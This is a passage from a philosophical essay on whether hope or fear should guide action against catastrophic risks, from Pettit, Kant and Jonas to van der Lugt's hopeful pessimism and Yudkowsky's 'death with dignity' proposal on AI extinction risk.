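In *What May I Hope?*, Döring (2014) makes a similar complaint using Pettit's own example of the builder. A homeowner who fears going into debt also wants to stay out of it. If she thinks she will probably go into debt, hoping in Pettit's sense means acting as if she won't, which makes debt more likely. Taking precautions in his sense means acting as if she will, and he gives her no way to choose between the two. Döring thinks Pettit has forgotten the proverb about hoping for the best and preparing for the worst. She is less convincing when she says that a patient who accepts a dangerous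 treatment cannot be acting as if he will survive. Pettit also allows people to act as if there is merely a *good chance* of what they hope for, and a patient who did that would accept the treatment.

Pettit can answer the second example by separating choosing a plan from carrying it out. He recommends hope because low confidence can stop people from acting effectively, but the planner doesn't need hope to compare two numbers. She should choose using her real credence of 10%, and then act hopefully on whatever she has chosen. This fits his remark about giving success the chance it really has, because there hope only restores a chance that discouragement would have reduced.

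His account of precaution suggests another answer, but a weaker one. He argues that the builder's advice can be consistent with decision theory because it reminds the homeowner how bad an overrun would be. Once she cares more about avoiding an overrun, planning for $110,000 may be the best choice even if she still thinks the price will probably be $100,000. The planner might likewise decide that the bold plan's success matters more than she had thought. At a 10% chance, though, success would have to be worth more than 200 units to justify the plan, and she already knows that it is worth 100.

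The first answer is better, but in a long project people have to choose more than once. Suppose the bold plan starts with a 30% chance of success, which makes it worth 30 units, and the planner rightly chooses it. A year later, new evidence cuts the chance to 10%, and the fallback is still available. She should switch, but Pettit's kind of hope would discourage her from doing so, since he values it partly for its stability "across the ups and downs of evidence". He says that people stick to ordinary plans "absent new evidence", but he wants hope to hold steady even when new evidence arrives. One solution is for her to set dates in advance for reviewing the evidence and choosing again with her real credence, and to act hopefully in between. This gives up some of the stability Pettit wanted, but someone with a good fallback needs to be able to switch to it when the evidence changes.

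Martin's view avoids this problem, because a 10% chance can be high enough to license daydreams and hard work but too low to justify giving up a guaranteed 20 units.

Hope might also correct the opposite mistake, in which people avoid a bold plan even though it is better. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf (2020) imagines two actions. Action A has benefits of 100, opportunity costs of 20 and a 30% chance of success, and Action B has benefits of 20, opportunity costs of 2 and a 70% chance. He subtracts the costs from the benefits and multiplies the result by the chance of success, which gives 24 for A and 12.6 for B. Someone might still avoid A because it will probably fail, and hope would then help her act rationally.

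The general point is right, but the example does not support it. Moellendorf counts the value of lost opportunities only when the action succeeds, even though people who try and fail have lost those opportunities too. If we subtract that value in both cases, A is worth 10 (30 minus 20) and B is worth 12 (14 minus 2). The person who shrinks from A is then making the better choice, which she would not make if she were hopeful.

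### Duty and demoralization

Kant bases hope on duty rather than on the likelihood of success. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he argues that people have a duty to work for the moral improvement of humanity. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so anyone who accepts this duty has to regard its goal as possible. History gives plenty of reasons for doubt, but Kant thinks only proof that the goal is impossible would release people from the duty, and until then they may hope. He adds that past failure is a poor reason to give up even a technical project such as balloon flight, which people had first managed only ten years earlier.

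Kant's argument permits hope at almost any odds, but only for ends that people have a duty to pursue. It is no guide to how likely success is or which plan to choose. Someone with a duty to prevent a disaster could fulfil it through the bold plan or the fallback, and the argument is no reason to favour the bold one. Kant's advice to read history looking for signs of moral progress is less defensible, and Pauline Kleingeld has called it a "confirmation bias". Someone who reads history this way may well find the encouragement she wants, but she should not use it to estimate the odds.

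Andrew Chignell and Jakob Huber have used Kant's ideas to explain how people avoid demoralization, or losing the will to do what they still think is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chignell (2018) applies Kant's moral argument to the food system, where one person's choices are very unlikely to make a difference. Huber (2019) argues that Kantian hope can keep people committed to political action when success looks unlikely. For both, hope supports a commitment that people already have. This kind of hope is safer than the kind Pettit describes, because people can keep their commitment without acting as if success were likely. Whether they need hope to keep it is partly a question for psychologists.

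Moellendorf thinks hope can also help people who calculate correctly and fail to cooperate as a result. He uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and get five years instead of one. Moellendorf suggests that hope for a just outcome can give people a reason to cooperate that does not depend on this calculation. But hoping that the other prisoner will stay silent is not enough, because a prisoner can go free by confessing if the other does stay silent. Hope about what others will do helps more when people would gladly do their share if they could count on others to do theirs, as in Pettit's groups.

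Catriona McKinnon argues against despair over climate change. André's *Climate Hope* (2022) cites her 2014 paper *Climate Change: Against Despair* on the danger that despair will help bring about the outcome people dread, and on hope as a way to prevent it. Her book *Climate Change and Political Theory* (2022), which Lenzi reviews, replies to several arguments for pessimism. She says some choices will be morally better than others even in a catastrophic future. She tells those who blame human nature that the question is still open, since humanity has never faced a problem like this one and people have given up consumption in other crises. Some pessimists also think democracies cannot cope, and she replies that other kinds of government might not do better.

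Lenzi points out that McKinnon's replies about human nature and democracy may not convince pessimists, and that an authoritarian state might cut emissions faster than a democracy. Those replies show at most that nobody has proved success impossible, which would satisfy Kant but give little comfort to anyone else. McKinnon's first reply is much stronger. Climate damage can be more or less severe, and as Lenzi says, every tenth of a degree of warming that people avoid makes the world less dangerous, so missing one target is no reason to stop. A disaster that would kill either everyone or no one can still be more or less likely, so the engineers' one percentage point is worth having for the same reason.

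### How low is too low?

Moellendorf argues that hope, like belief, must meet some threshold of probability or evidence to be reasonable, though a much lower one. His example is someone who hopes that Angela Merkel will become president of the United States. The Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, and although Congress and the states could amend it, they almost certainly won't. Moellendorf therefore finds this hope unreasonable, even though its fulfillment is possible.

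He declines to say how much evidence hope requires, but thinks the threshold varies with how much a person could lose by hoping, much as courts demand more proof in a criminal case than in a civil one. A patient with little to lose can hope for a cure on very thin evidence. A political campaign needs better evidence if hoping for victory encourages a strategy that could end in a crushing defeat. People can lose a great deal by hoping because hope takes up time and rules out other things. A dying woman who daydreams about recovery may never plan her estate, and an activist set on sweeping change may turn down modest reforms that are within reach.

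Moellendorf also concludes that critics of a hope must show that it fails to meet the threshold, since hope can ward off anxiety and help people cooperate. He still wants hope to have some support, and in his later book *Mobilizing Hope* he asks for "hope-makers". André describes these as evidence that an outcome is possible, which also makes the outcome more probable. Lenzi objects that climate activists seem to treat a lack of such evidence as a reason to do more. But Lenzi also says that these activists are showing courage, and that anger can motivate people just as well. If courage or anger drives them, they are not a counterexample to a rule about hope.

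Stockdale also argues for a minimum probability. One reason comes from her work with Milona, which treats hope as similar to an emotion. They argue that strong hope is out of place when the odds are not encouraging, just as fear is out of place when nothing is frightening. Rioux reports that, on this view, Bess is right to hope for a cure but hopes too strongly given her 1% chance.

Stockdale's *Hope Under Oppression* adds practical reasons to be cautious about hope. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that people whose hopes for justice are repeatedly disappointed can become bitter, and that bitterness can lead to despair and inaction. She also warns that politicians and companies may sell hope to oppressed people to keep them from fighting for change. She still thinks hope can be worth these risks.

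The best reply is that low odds alone do not make any of these hopes wrong. Martin thinks that when we criticize someone for hoping for something very unlikely, we usually mean that the person would be better off without the hope. If Bess should give up her hope, it is because she has something more important to do with the time she has left. The odds matter because they affect whether the hope is worth what she gives up for it. Döring mentions parents who never give up hope that their abducted child will come home, though they know the chance is almost nil. Few people would call them irrational, but someone who hoped for a Merkel presidency at the same odds would seem silly. Our different reactions must come from something other than the odds.

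A fixed threshold would also have odd results. Suppose the threshold were 5%, and ten teams were each working on a safeguard with an independent 3% chance of success. No team could rationally hope that its own safeguard would work, but all of them could hope that at least one of the ten would, since the chance of that is about 26%. Moellendorf avoids this problem by letting the threshold vary, but a varying threshold is harder to apply. According to André, Moellendorf thought in 2022 that uncertainty about the climate and about what people would do still left room to hope for keeping warming below 1.5°C. A year later, Lenzi wrote that the window for that target had effectively closed. They could not use Moellendorf's threshold to settle whether the hope was still reasonable.

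### What would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is verbal. Moellendorf includes the downsides of hoping in his threshold, while Martin considers them separately, when judging whether the hope serves a person's ends. They would give much the same advice to the patient and the activist. The word "hope" is also ambiguous. Milona and Stockdale object to *strong* hopes at very low odds, while someone who says that any possibility is enough may only mean that a person can want a cure and keep an open mind.

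The remaining question is whether a hope that is harmless, useful and accurate about the odds could still be irrational because the outcome is so unlikely. Imagine a woman adrift in a lifeboat who has done everything she can to attract attention. She knows her chance of rescue is one in a million, and hoping strongly for it makes her last days easier. Martin would find nothing wrong with her hope. Milona and Stockdale would have to say that it is too strong for such discouraging odds, even though she has good reason to keep it.

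Döring would say that the comfort gives the woman a reason to *make* herself hope, which is different from a reason *to* hope. Döring thinks Pascal's wager has the same problem, because it gives people a reason to get themselves to believe in God but no evidence that he exists. Whether the woman is making a mistake therefore depends on what hope is. If hope involves seeing the odds as encouraging, she sees them wrongly. If it only directs her attention or efforts, as Chignell and Pettit think, only her credence could be mistaken, and it is correct.

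The dispute is also partly empirical. If people who hope for very unlikely outcomes tend to overestimate their chances or neglect their backup plans, then even Martin has reason to accept a minimum probability as a rule of thumb. If they don't, the rule would only deprive people like the woman in the lifeboat of some comfort.

The threshold for rational hope does not determine whether the engineers should go to work. If the threshold is 10%, they could not rationally hope that the island will survive, but each engineer's work would still save five lives a year on average.

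## The case for fear over hope

If the engineers should go to work whether or not they can rationally hope, they may not need hope at all. Several philosophers have gone further and argued that people are better off without it. Two of them, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, wrote about technological catastrophe and thought fear should replace hope.

### The older charge

Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him. He thought both come from an anxious mind looking too far ahead, and that people should adapt to the present instead. Spinoza described hope as joy mixed with sadness, because a hopeful person knows the good outcome may not come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought hope and fear make people easy victims of superstition. Thomas Homer-Dixon, in The Globe and Mail (2020), quotes Spinoza's view that hope indicates "a lack of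 knowledge and a weakness of mind".

These are criticisms of fear as much as of hope. Seneca's remedy would also be dangerous here, because governments need years to negotiate a treaty on engineered pathogens, and somebody has to start thinking about it long before an outbreak. Spinoza is right that a person who knew everything would have no use for hope, but nobody knows whether the treaty will hold. Spinoza himself thought that good laws can motivate people by giving them something to hope for, and that hope moves free peoples more than fear does.

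Schopenhauer gives the case for fear more support. He thought hope makes what we wish for seem probable. He conceded that it can motivate the intellect and sharpens perception by making some things stand out, but he thought it often hides other things that matter. An engineer who hopes that a laboratory's filters will hold might remember every test they passed and overlook a worn seal. Clara could have reached her 60% in the same way.

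But fear can mislead people too, by making what they dread seem probable. Anyone who prefers fear on Schopenhauer's grounds therefore needs a further reason, such as that false alarms do less harm than missed dangers. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast because missing a fire would be much worse. Jonas made this kind of argument about the survival of humanity, and it depends on how much harm the false alarms do.

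### Anders and hope that leaves the work to others

Anders was a German philosopher who spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he told readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking, so that they would not begin the day under the illusion that the world is stable. Individuals have always been mortal, he wrote, but now someone could kill humanity as a whole, and the past would die with it. He wanted people to have the courage to be as afraid as the danger warranted. In a later set of theses, he asked for a fear that would drive them into the streets rather than into shelters.

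By 1987, Anders was telling people to avoid hope. He argued that nobody acts out of hope and that everyone who hopes leaves the improvement to some other authority. He had long suspected that people hold comforting beliefs about the future because they want comfort. Mackowitz (2017) describes an argument in Anders's papers that people in industrial capitalism constantly need the idea of progress to calm themselves, because their competitive economy has no goal of its own.

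In the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Hoping against hope*, Christoph Jäger finds similar complaints in writers from Seneca to Camus and calls them the passivity objection. The objection has had supporters outside philosophy too. Homer-Dixon quotes Gene La Rocque, an American rear admiral who planned wars at the Pentagon and later campaigned for nuclear détente. La Rocque called hoping "a futile mental exercise" and said that people who want a better world should do what they can to bring it about.

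The objection goes wrong because Anders mistook what the philosopher Victoria McGeer calls wishful hope for the whole of hope. People who hope this way rely on outside powers to bring about what they want, which McGeer sees as hoping badly. In *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), she grants that people often hope for things they cannot affect and can only wait. They may hope that the weather improves, that a friend's test results are good, or that nobody was hurt in yesterday's fire. But she argues that a person who hopes well admits the limits of her powers, keeps her energy directed at the goal anyway, and stays ready to act when acting can help.

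Jäger attributes the mistake to the examples critics choose. Someone who has bought a lottery ticket can do nothing more to win. A student who hopes to pass an exam doesn't control the questions, but she can study, and her hope gives her a reason to. Preventing a catastrophe is mostly like passing the exam, although it can feel a lot like the lottery to a person with little influence.

Anders also treated fear and hope unequally. He knew that fear can make people hide, so he asked for the kind that makes them march. He could also have asked for the right kind of hope. Perhaps he did not mean "everyone" literally, since *Panikmacher ein Ehrenwort*, Soziopolis' review of a collection of his essays, describes exaggeration as his way of conveying truth.

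Taken less literally, the warning applies well to dangers that many parties have to reduce together. Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to fund a network to detect new pathogens, and the network needs money from eight of them. Each government can keep its own money and hope that eight of the others will pay. If all ten do this, the network gets no money. Pettit's groups avoid this problem because their members want to contribute, while each of these governments is looking for a reason not to.

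Anders himself did not give up. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his view that "repeated frustration does not refute the need for repeating the effort". He wanted humanity to survive, thought it might, and kept working for it. Many philosophers who define hope would say he had it, even if he called it something else.

### Jonas's argument

Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979, partly as an answer to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. He worried less than Anders did about nuclear war, because he thought ordinary fear of death could mostly prevent it. He was more concerned about slow catastrophes, in which growing production, consumption and population start processes that people can no longer stop. People don't fear these instinctively, because those who cause them will not live to suffer the worst.

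His solution was a "heuristics of fear", meaning a way of using fear to discover what matters. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes the main steps of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Modern technology gives people the power to destroy humanity or to change it beyond recognition.
2. They cannot predict the long-term effects of using this power well enough to rule those outcomes out.
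3. Nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on an action.
4. Therefore, if an action might ruin humanity, that forecast should take priority over any forecast of the good it would do.
5. People find out what they value by imagining its loss, because they know what they don't want much sooner than what they want.
6. Fear of distant harm does not come naturally, so people have to cultivate it by imagining the harm and letting it affect them.
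7. Therefore, people who are deciding about a powerful technology should consult their fears before their wishes.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, treats this premise as a corrective to "our rampant meliorism", meaning unlimited trust in technological progress. James's meliorism was more modest, and he could have accepted the premise, since he did not think progress was guaranteed either.

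The fifth premise is that imagining a disaster, even an unlikely one, can teach us what we value. Someone who reads a story about a drug that makes everybody content and obedient may recoil and realize that she cares about freedom more than contentment. Jonas said that such thought experiments serve as illustrations, not proofs. But recoil is an unreliable guide, because people also recoil from what is merely unfamiliar. Many were horrified by the first "test-tube babies" and later came to see IVF as ordinary medicine.

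The fourth step is deciding what to do, where the likelihood of the disaster matters a great deal. With enough imagination, someone could invent a chain of events leading from almost any vaccine to human extinction. Nobody can apply a moral principle to a particular vaccine without asking how credible the forecast of disaster is, even if Jonas was right that the principle can be certain when the forecast that led us to it is not.

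The sixth premise includes Jonas's unusual claim that people who do not feel afraid of a distant danger have an obligation to become so. This is stronger than what parents mean in an example from Ferguson's *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, when they tell a child not to fear the monsters under the bed. The parents mean that fear doesn't fit the facts, since there are no monsters. Nobody can feel fear on command, but Jonas asks only that people educate themselves into a readiness to feel it. That seems possible, for the same reason that people can slowly change what they tend to notice. The exercise resembles what Bovens thinks people do when they hope, except that they picture the bad outcome.

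### When every option is dangerous

Jonas's rule works best when people would risk humanity for a benefit they could live without. It doesn't settle what to do when both acting and not acting might ruin humanity.

Suppose the planet has warmed badly, and governments are considering whether to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Some scientists warn that without spraying, the warming could end in humanity's ruin. Others warn that spraying could also end in ruin if a war interrupted it and the heat returned all at once. Either choice would stake humanity's existence, so the third premise rules out both, even though the governments have to make one of them.

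A defender could reply that Jonas's axiom mentions only "the hazards of action", so people may always hold back. But burning coal is also an action, and Jonas told people to include humanity's future in what they will, which someone who lets a preventable disaster happen fails to do. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch for AI raises the same problem, because a government that abused it might set up a permanent tyranny, which could well destroy what Jonas called the essence of humanity.

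The best way to fix Jonas's rule is to replace the ban on gambling with an instruction to take the smallest gamble. People would choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider other benefits only when the chances are about equal. If the chance of ruin is 4% without spraying and 1% with it, governments should spray, even at great expense; if the figures are reversed, they should not. The new rule keeps the best part of Jonas's view, because it would still forbid accepting a much higher risk of extinction in return for cheaper energy.

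Jonas might object to the words "about equal", because they let people accept slightly more risk for a large benefit. But without them, people would have to choose an option with a 1.00% chance of ruin over one that had a 1.01% chance but would also end world poverty, even though nobody can estimate such risks to a hundredth of a percentage point.

A more serious problem is that the repaired rule requires estimates, while the second premise is that people cannot predict well. People can sometimes tell which of two dangers is greater without estimating either. When they can't, they have reason to choose the option that is easiest to undo, so that they can learn more and choose again. A small, brief spraying trial would risk much less than a full programme. They should also look for a third option that avoids both dangers. Fear gives them a reason to look, but they are unlikely to start unless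 they think such an option might exist.

The revised rule also requires people to count the harm done by false alarms, which Jonas's original rule lets them ignore. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, fear of nuclear power led Germany to close its nuclear plants sooner than it had planned. Germany then burned more coal than it otherwise would have, which increased the danger from coal.

### Fear in politics

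Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the austerity he thought necessary. He considered whether the world might need a well-meaning tyranny, and even a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the good of the city. Critics have called this authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas was using his own method, frightening readers with the prospect of tyranny so that they would change before anyone forced them to. This reading is plausible, but if readers know that an author may frighten them for their own good, they have less reason to believe his next forecast. The heuristics of fear depends on people believing such forecasts.

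The best-known political case for fear is much simpler. In January 2019, the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, then sixteen, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that she didn't want its members' hope. "I want you to panic," she said. She asked them to feel the fear she felt every day and then to act as if their house were on fire. Rosenberger reads her as arguing that only fear drives people to act decisively, while hope, as people usually understand it, lulls them into a false calm.

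Thunberg rejected the kind of hope that adults say they owe to the young, which takes no effort to offer and can take the place of cutting emissions. McGeer could reject that kind of hope too. Thunberg was also speaking to people who ran companies and governments and could act on their fear as soon as they got home. The same message might harm someone without that power, like the woman from Kiritimati who withdrew in despair. Thunberg wanted the urgency of an emergency, which is closer to Jonas's deliberate fear than to panic, since someone who panics in a burning house may forget to wake the neighbours. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether frightening messages produce that urgency.

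### What fear and hope share

Thunberg's comparison to a burning house makes sense only if people can still save the house, and Anders likewise assumed that people could still prevent nuclear war. According to Real Life's *Balance of Terrors*, he called the time since 1945 a "reprieve", which people must act to prolong. In *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, his 1986 address to an international congress of physicians against nuclear war, he greeted his audience as contemporaries of the end times and said their duty was to avoid becoming contemporaries of the end of time, a duty they could have only if the end was not already certain.

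Hume thought hope and fear go together because people considering an uncertain event quickly alternate between imagining that it happens and imagining that it doesn't, and so feel joy and grief by turns. The mixture is hope if joy is stronger and fear if grief is. On this view, someone who gives safety a 10% chance would probably feel mostly fear and a little hope. Chignell's theory allows for more hope than that, as in Ana's case.

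People can fear what they know is coming. A prisoner who is certain that he will be executed at dawn may be terrified, but his fear can't help him avoid the execution. Jonas and Anders wanted fear to help people avoid a catastrophe, which it can do only if the outcome is open and depends partly on what people do. A fatalist may have no idea whether the missiles will fly, and may hope and fear as intensely as anyone, but neither feeling gives him a reason to do anything about them.

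## Acting without expecting success

Some good reasons for acting don't depend on the odds of success. A nurse sits with a dying patient without expecting him to recover, and a witness tells the truth at a rigged trial without expecting the judge to believe her. Kant's appeal to duty is similar. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, Mara van der Lugt (2025) asks people facing climate change to act for reasons of this kind, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed something similar for people who expect AI to cause human extinction. Neither wants people to count on success, but they differ greatly on the role the odds should play.

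### Why optimism breaks

In the introduction to her book (Spanish edition *Pesimismo con esperanza*, 2026), van der Lugt quotes Noam Chomsky's claim that people can either be pessimists, give up and help the worst to happen, or be optimists and seize whatever opportunities exist. She thinks Chomsky is attacking fatalism rather than pessimism, because a pessimist takes a dark view of the future but can still try to change it.

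Van der Lugt also thinks optimism is fragile. One campaigner might prepare for a climate summit because she expects governments to reach a deal, while another expects them to fail but thinks people ought to press them anyway. If the summit fails, the first campaigner loses her reason for working, but the second keeps hers because she wasn't counting on a deal. Van der Lugt compares pessimistic activism to a slow-burning fire that does not need successes as fuel.

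This argument is a stronger objection to relying on success than to expecting it. An optimist who also thinks the work is her duty still has a reason to continue after a defeat. Dev, who gave safety a 95% chance because the evidence supported it, will probably never face the disappointment. Psychologists would have to test whether pessimists persist longer.

She also objects on moral grounds. Insisting that everyone controls their own happiness can be cruel, because it makes people who suffer feel responsible for their suffering as well. A farmer who has lost her land to drought gains little from being told to stay positive. Politicians can also use cheerful promises to disguise inaction, which van der Lugt calls "hope washing". Mares (2025), in *Imagine Sisyphus happy*, gives the example of Australian parties that promise to manage climate change without restricting coal and gas projects.

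### Green hope and blue hope

Van der Lugt distinguishes two kinds of hope, which she names after two versions of *Hope*, a painting by the Victorian artist G. F. Watts. He painted a greenish version first and a blue one soon afterwards. The painting shows a blindfolded woman sitting on a globe and bending to hear the last string of her lyre. G. K. Chesterton suggested that anyone who came across it by chance would think its title was *Despair*. Watts said that hope need not imply expectation.

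Green hope is the expectation that good will come. Blue hope is "sustained action in the face of likely failure, motivated by love and determination". *Hope Without God?*, a hostile review in First Things, quotes this definition. Ana works on safeguards although she gives safety only a 10% chance. She would have blue hope if she worked because she thought she had to try. The Czech dissident Václav Havel similarly distinguished hope for results from a state of mind he called "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out".

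One of van der Lugt's examples is the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943, in which Jewish fighters had almost no chance of defeating the Germans. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* quotes her view that they were right to fight "for reasons of justice, dignity, and solidarity, if not victory". Few people would say that the fighters wasted their effort, but they gave up little by fighting, because they had good reason to believe that the Germans would kill them either way. A campaigner who could spend her years on something else gives up more, so she has more reason to ask what her effort will achieve.

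### Camus and the odds

Much of this comes from Albert Camus. The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025) quotes van der Lugt describing Camus's philosophy of action as "stripped from any confidence of victory". Camus was wary of hope in any great idea, religious or secular, that distracts people from reality. On her reading, he thought people must prevent suffering as best they can because they owe it to one another.

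In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus retells the legend of Sisyphus, a king whom Zeus condemns to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and says we must imagine him happy. In Camus's novel *The Plague*, Dr Rieux treats patients he has little hope of saving. His friend Tarrou helps because he thinks anyone who does nothing is on the side of the disease. Rieux is the better model for people who want to prevent a catastrophe, because he wants his patients to live. Sisyphus can find value only in the pushing, since it achieves nothing.

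Rieux still needs to know the odds to decide how best to carry out his duty to help, even though the duty itself does not depend on them. If he had one dose of serum that had a 40% chance of saving one patient and a 5% chance of saving another, he would owe care to both but should give the serum to the first. Similarly, an activist who accepts van der Lugt's view may be right to keep trying whatever happens, but if she has to choose between a protest and a lawsuit, she should ask which is more likely to work.

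### Whether hopeful pessimism is a contradiction

A reviewer in First Things, an American religious magazine, calls the phrase "hopeful pessimism" an oxymoron and a "confusing lexical cul-de-sac". According to the reviewer, many climate activists say it is already too late to do anything meaningful about warming. The reviewer argues that if they believe this, their hope is irrational and their efforts are futile, and if they don't, they have an ordinary hope that might come true and are not really pessimists. The reviewer thinks van der Lugt wants to rescue activists from the implications of their own beliefs.

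Van der Lugt's best answer is that the dilemma leaves out the cases between certain failure and likely success. A pessimist expects the bad outcome but may be uncertain about it, and she says that where there is uncertainty there is hope. That makes "hopeful pessimism" coherent on the definitions of hope most philosophers use. "Too late" is also ambiguous, because people can no longer prevent all the harm from climate change but can still prevent some of it.

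This answer doesn't cover van der Lugt's further claim that people may have reason to fight even when they have no reason to believe they will survive, which she still calls a form of hope. The reviewer has a point here, because such people may be acting from duty alone, which was also the problem with Hu's working hope. It would be clearer to say that people can have good reasons to act without hope, and van der Lugt's practical advice would stay the same.

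Saying "we have to try regardless" can also hide how bad the odds are. An activist who says it doesn't have to specify whether the chance of success is 20% or 0.2%, and her listeners may assume whichever they prefer. Van der Lugt can reply that optimists hide bad odds far more often, and that she wants people to face the dark forecast first. According to New Humanist, she thinks pessimism encourages a more honest assessment of what is working. That is a fair reply, but an honest account of the odds needs at least a rough figure, because people could use the same gloomy tone for 20% as for 0.2%.

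In *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, Rochelle finds a related problem with treating pessimism as a virtue. If a virtuous pessimist expects the worst whatever the evidence, she gives up the clear-sightedness that van der Lugt values. If she expects the worst only because the evidence supports it, she is just reasoning well, and the same skill would make her optimistic about Dev's danger. Rochelle suggests that pessimism might be a set of virtues, such as moral courage and intellectual honesty. That would solve the problem, but optimists can have those virtues too.

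### Radical hope and extinction

Van der Lugt also discusses Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006), a book about the Crow, a Native American people who had to move onto a reservation in the 1880s. Crow warriors had shown their courage through feats in battle, such as striking an armed enemy with a stick. Once the fighting between tribes ended, no act could count as courage in that sense, and much else that had made a Crow life good also lost its meaning. Their chief, Plenty Coups, still led them believing that they would find a good way to live, though he could not say what it would be. Lear describes such hope as looking to "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is" (quoted in Diaz, *It's a Time for Radical Hope*, 2016).

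Van der Lugt concludes that climate change is not destroying our own moral concepts in this way, because "we know what we have to do". In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, Thaler (2023) uses Lear's idea to defend writers who think it is too late to save our civilization. One of them, Roy Scranton, says that it is "already dead" and wants people to preserve human knowledge in stories that he compares to arks. Critics call these writers fatalists. Thaler replies that they still depend on a radical hope that something good will emerge, although they refuse to say what it will be.

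Extinction is different because it leaves no survivors. Plenty Coups could not describe the good life to come, but he expected there to be Crow who would live it. An ark is useful only if somebody survives to open it. If humanity dies out, nobody will be there to work out a new kind of courage and, as Anders wrote, the past will die as well.

Radical hope is a better fit for catastrophes that people survive than for extinction. Such catastrophes include the collapse of civilization, or a future in which AI systems do everything and people have to discover what their lives are for. Someone facing extinction might hope that other creatures will flourish after us, or that another intelligent species will evolve. This could count as radical hope, since nobody can say what such a species would value, but it is not a hope for humanity. Hoping that the forecast of extinction is wrong is ordinary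 hope for an unlikely outcome.

Extinction also weakens one of van der Lugt's own arguments. According to Mares, she dislikes comparing climate change to a comet that wipes out life on Earth, because climate change is neither immediate nor total. However bad it gets, people will still have suffering to prevent, so she prefers the slogan "now and forever" to "now or never". Human extinction would be total, and there would be nobody left to help. But people would still have a duty to try to prevent it, even if nobody survived to remember their efforts.

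### Death with dignity

In April 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an attitude for people who think extinction is nearly certain. He believed nobody had a workable strategy for making powerful AI systems safe. He wrote that humanity's chance of survival was so small that doubling it would only take it from "0% to 0%", and that people find it hard to keep working for a change like that. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival. He published this on April Fools' Day, but Ladish reported in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* having heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days.

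Yudkowsky means something very different by "dignity" than van der Lugt does. She thinks the fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto acted with dignity even though they could not win. Yudkowsky thinks a project earns no dignity if it doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival, however brave the people working on it are. He wants people to care about the outcome as much as ever but to stop counting on a good one.

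For him, dignity also means continuing to live mentally in the world one believes to be real. He was warning against the temptation to assume that a plan will work because everyone will die anyway if it can't. People who reason this way seldom stop at one assumption. As we saw, three assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, leave a researcher planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%.

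Yudkowsky also thought that if good luck came, it probably wouldn't be the particular miracle someone had counted on. He argued that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept an accurate picture of a bad situation and were ready to take advantage of a surprise. For example, the director of a safety laboratory might dismiss all her engineers because she assumes that governments will ban dangerous AI. If someone then discovered a promising technical fix instead, she would have no one to test it.

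### Changing the goal instead of the belief

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* presents the proposal as one of three ways to avoid inaction. Someone who badly wants humanity to survive but sees no decent chance of it may do nothing. She could try to change her psychology, but that is hard. She could persuade herself that the odds are better than they are. Or she could keep her beliefs and change her goal from humanity's survival to raising the log odds of it. Changing the goal is supposed to be safer than adopting a false belief because beliefs are connected, so one false belief leads to others and then to bad decisions.

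Changing a belief can lead to bad decisions, as when Clara turned down a worthwhile shelter because she thought the chance of safety was 60%. Changing a goal can lead to the same mistake. The shelter would reduce the losses from a disaster but wouldn't make the disaster less likely, so someone who cared only about the log odds of avoiding the disaster would also turn it down, even if she knew the chance of safety was 10%. People who change their goal may also settle for a respectable effort. The same post compares the change to "trying to try" rather than trying.

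The post also includes a reading of the proposal as partly a warning against rash acts. On this reading, nobody can calculate all the consequences of an extreme plan, and a plan that looks bad to many people probably is bad.

### Ladish's reply

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to calling it "dying with dignity", which suggests a terminally ill patient who has accepted death. A card player looking for her outs also knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to win until the game is over. Ladish found hope motivating and thought it was compatible with long odds. A leading AI safety researcher had also just told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were discouraging.

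Ladish distinguished outs, which have to go right if humanity is to avoid extinction, from comfortable improbabilities. This was his answer to the concern that an out is just the kind of chosen miracle Yudkowsky warned against. For example, an engineer might give governments only a 5% chance of signing an AI treaty but still design inspections for it, because if they do sign, they will need a way to catch cheats. She would make the mistake Yudkowsky warned against only if she made her other decisions as if the treaty were coming.

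Several readers had doubts about Ladish's version. One defended Yudkowsky's, arguing that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people may still sense that one plan is more dignified than another, which helps them choose. Another also thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan, but expected a hundred people who were all playing to their outs to work at cross purposes. A third expected Ladish's post to help most readers, but said the advice could do harm even if only a few people misunderstood it, because it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem.

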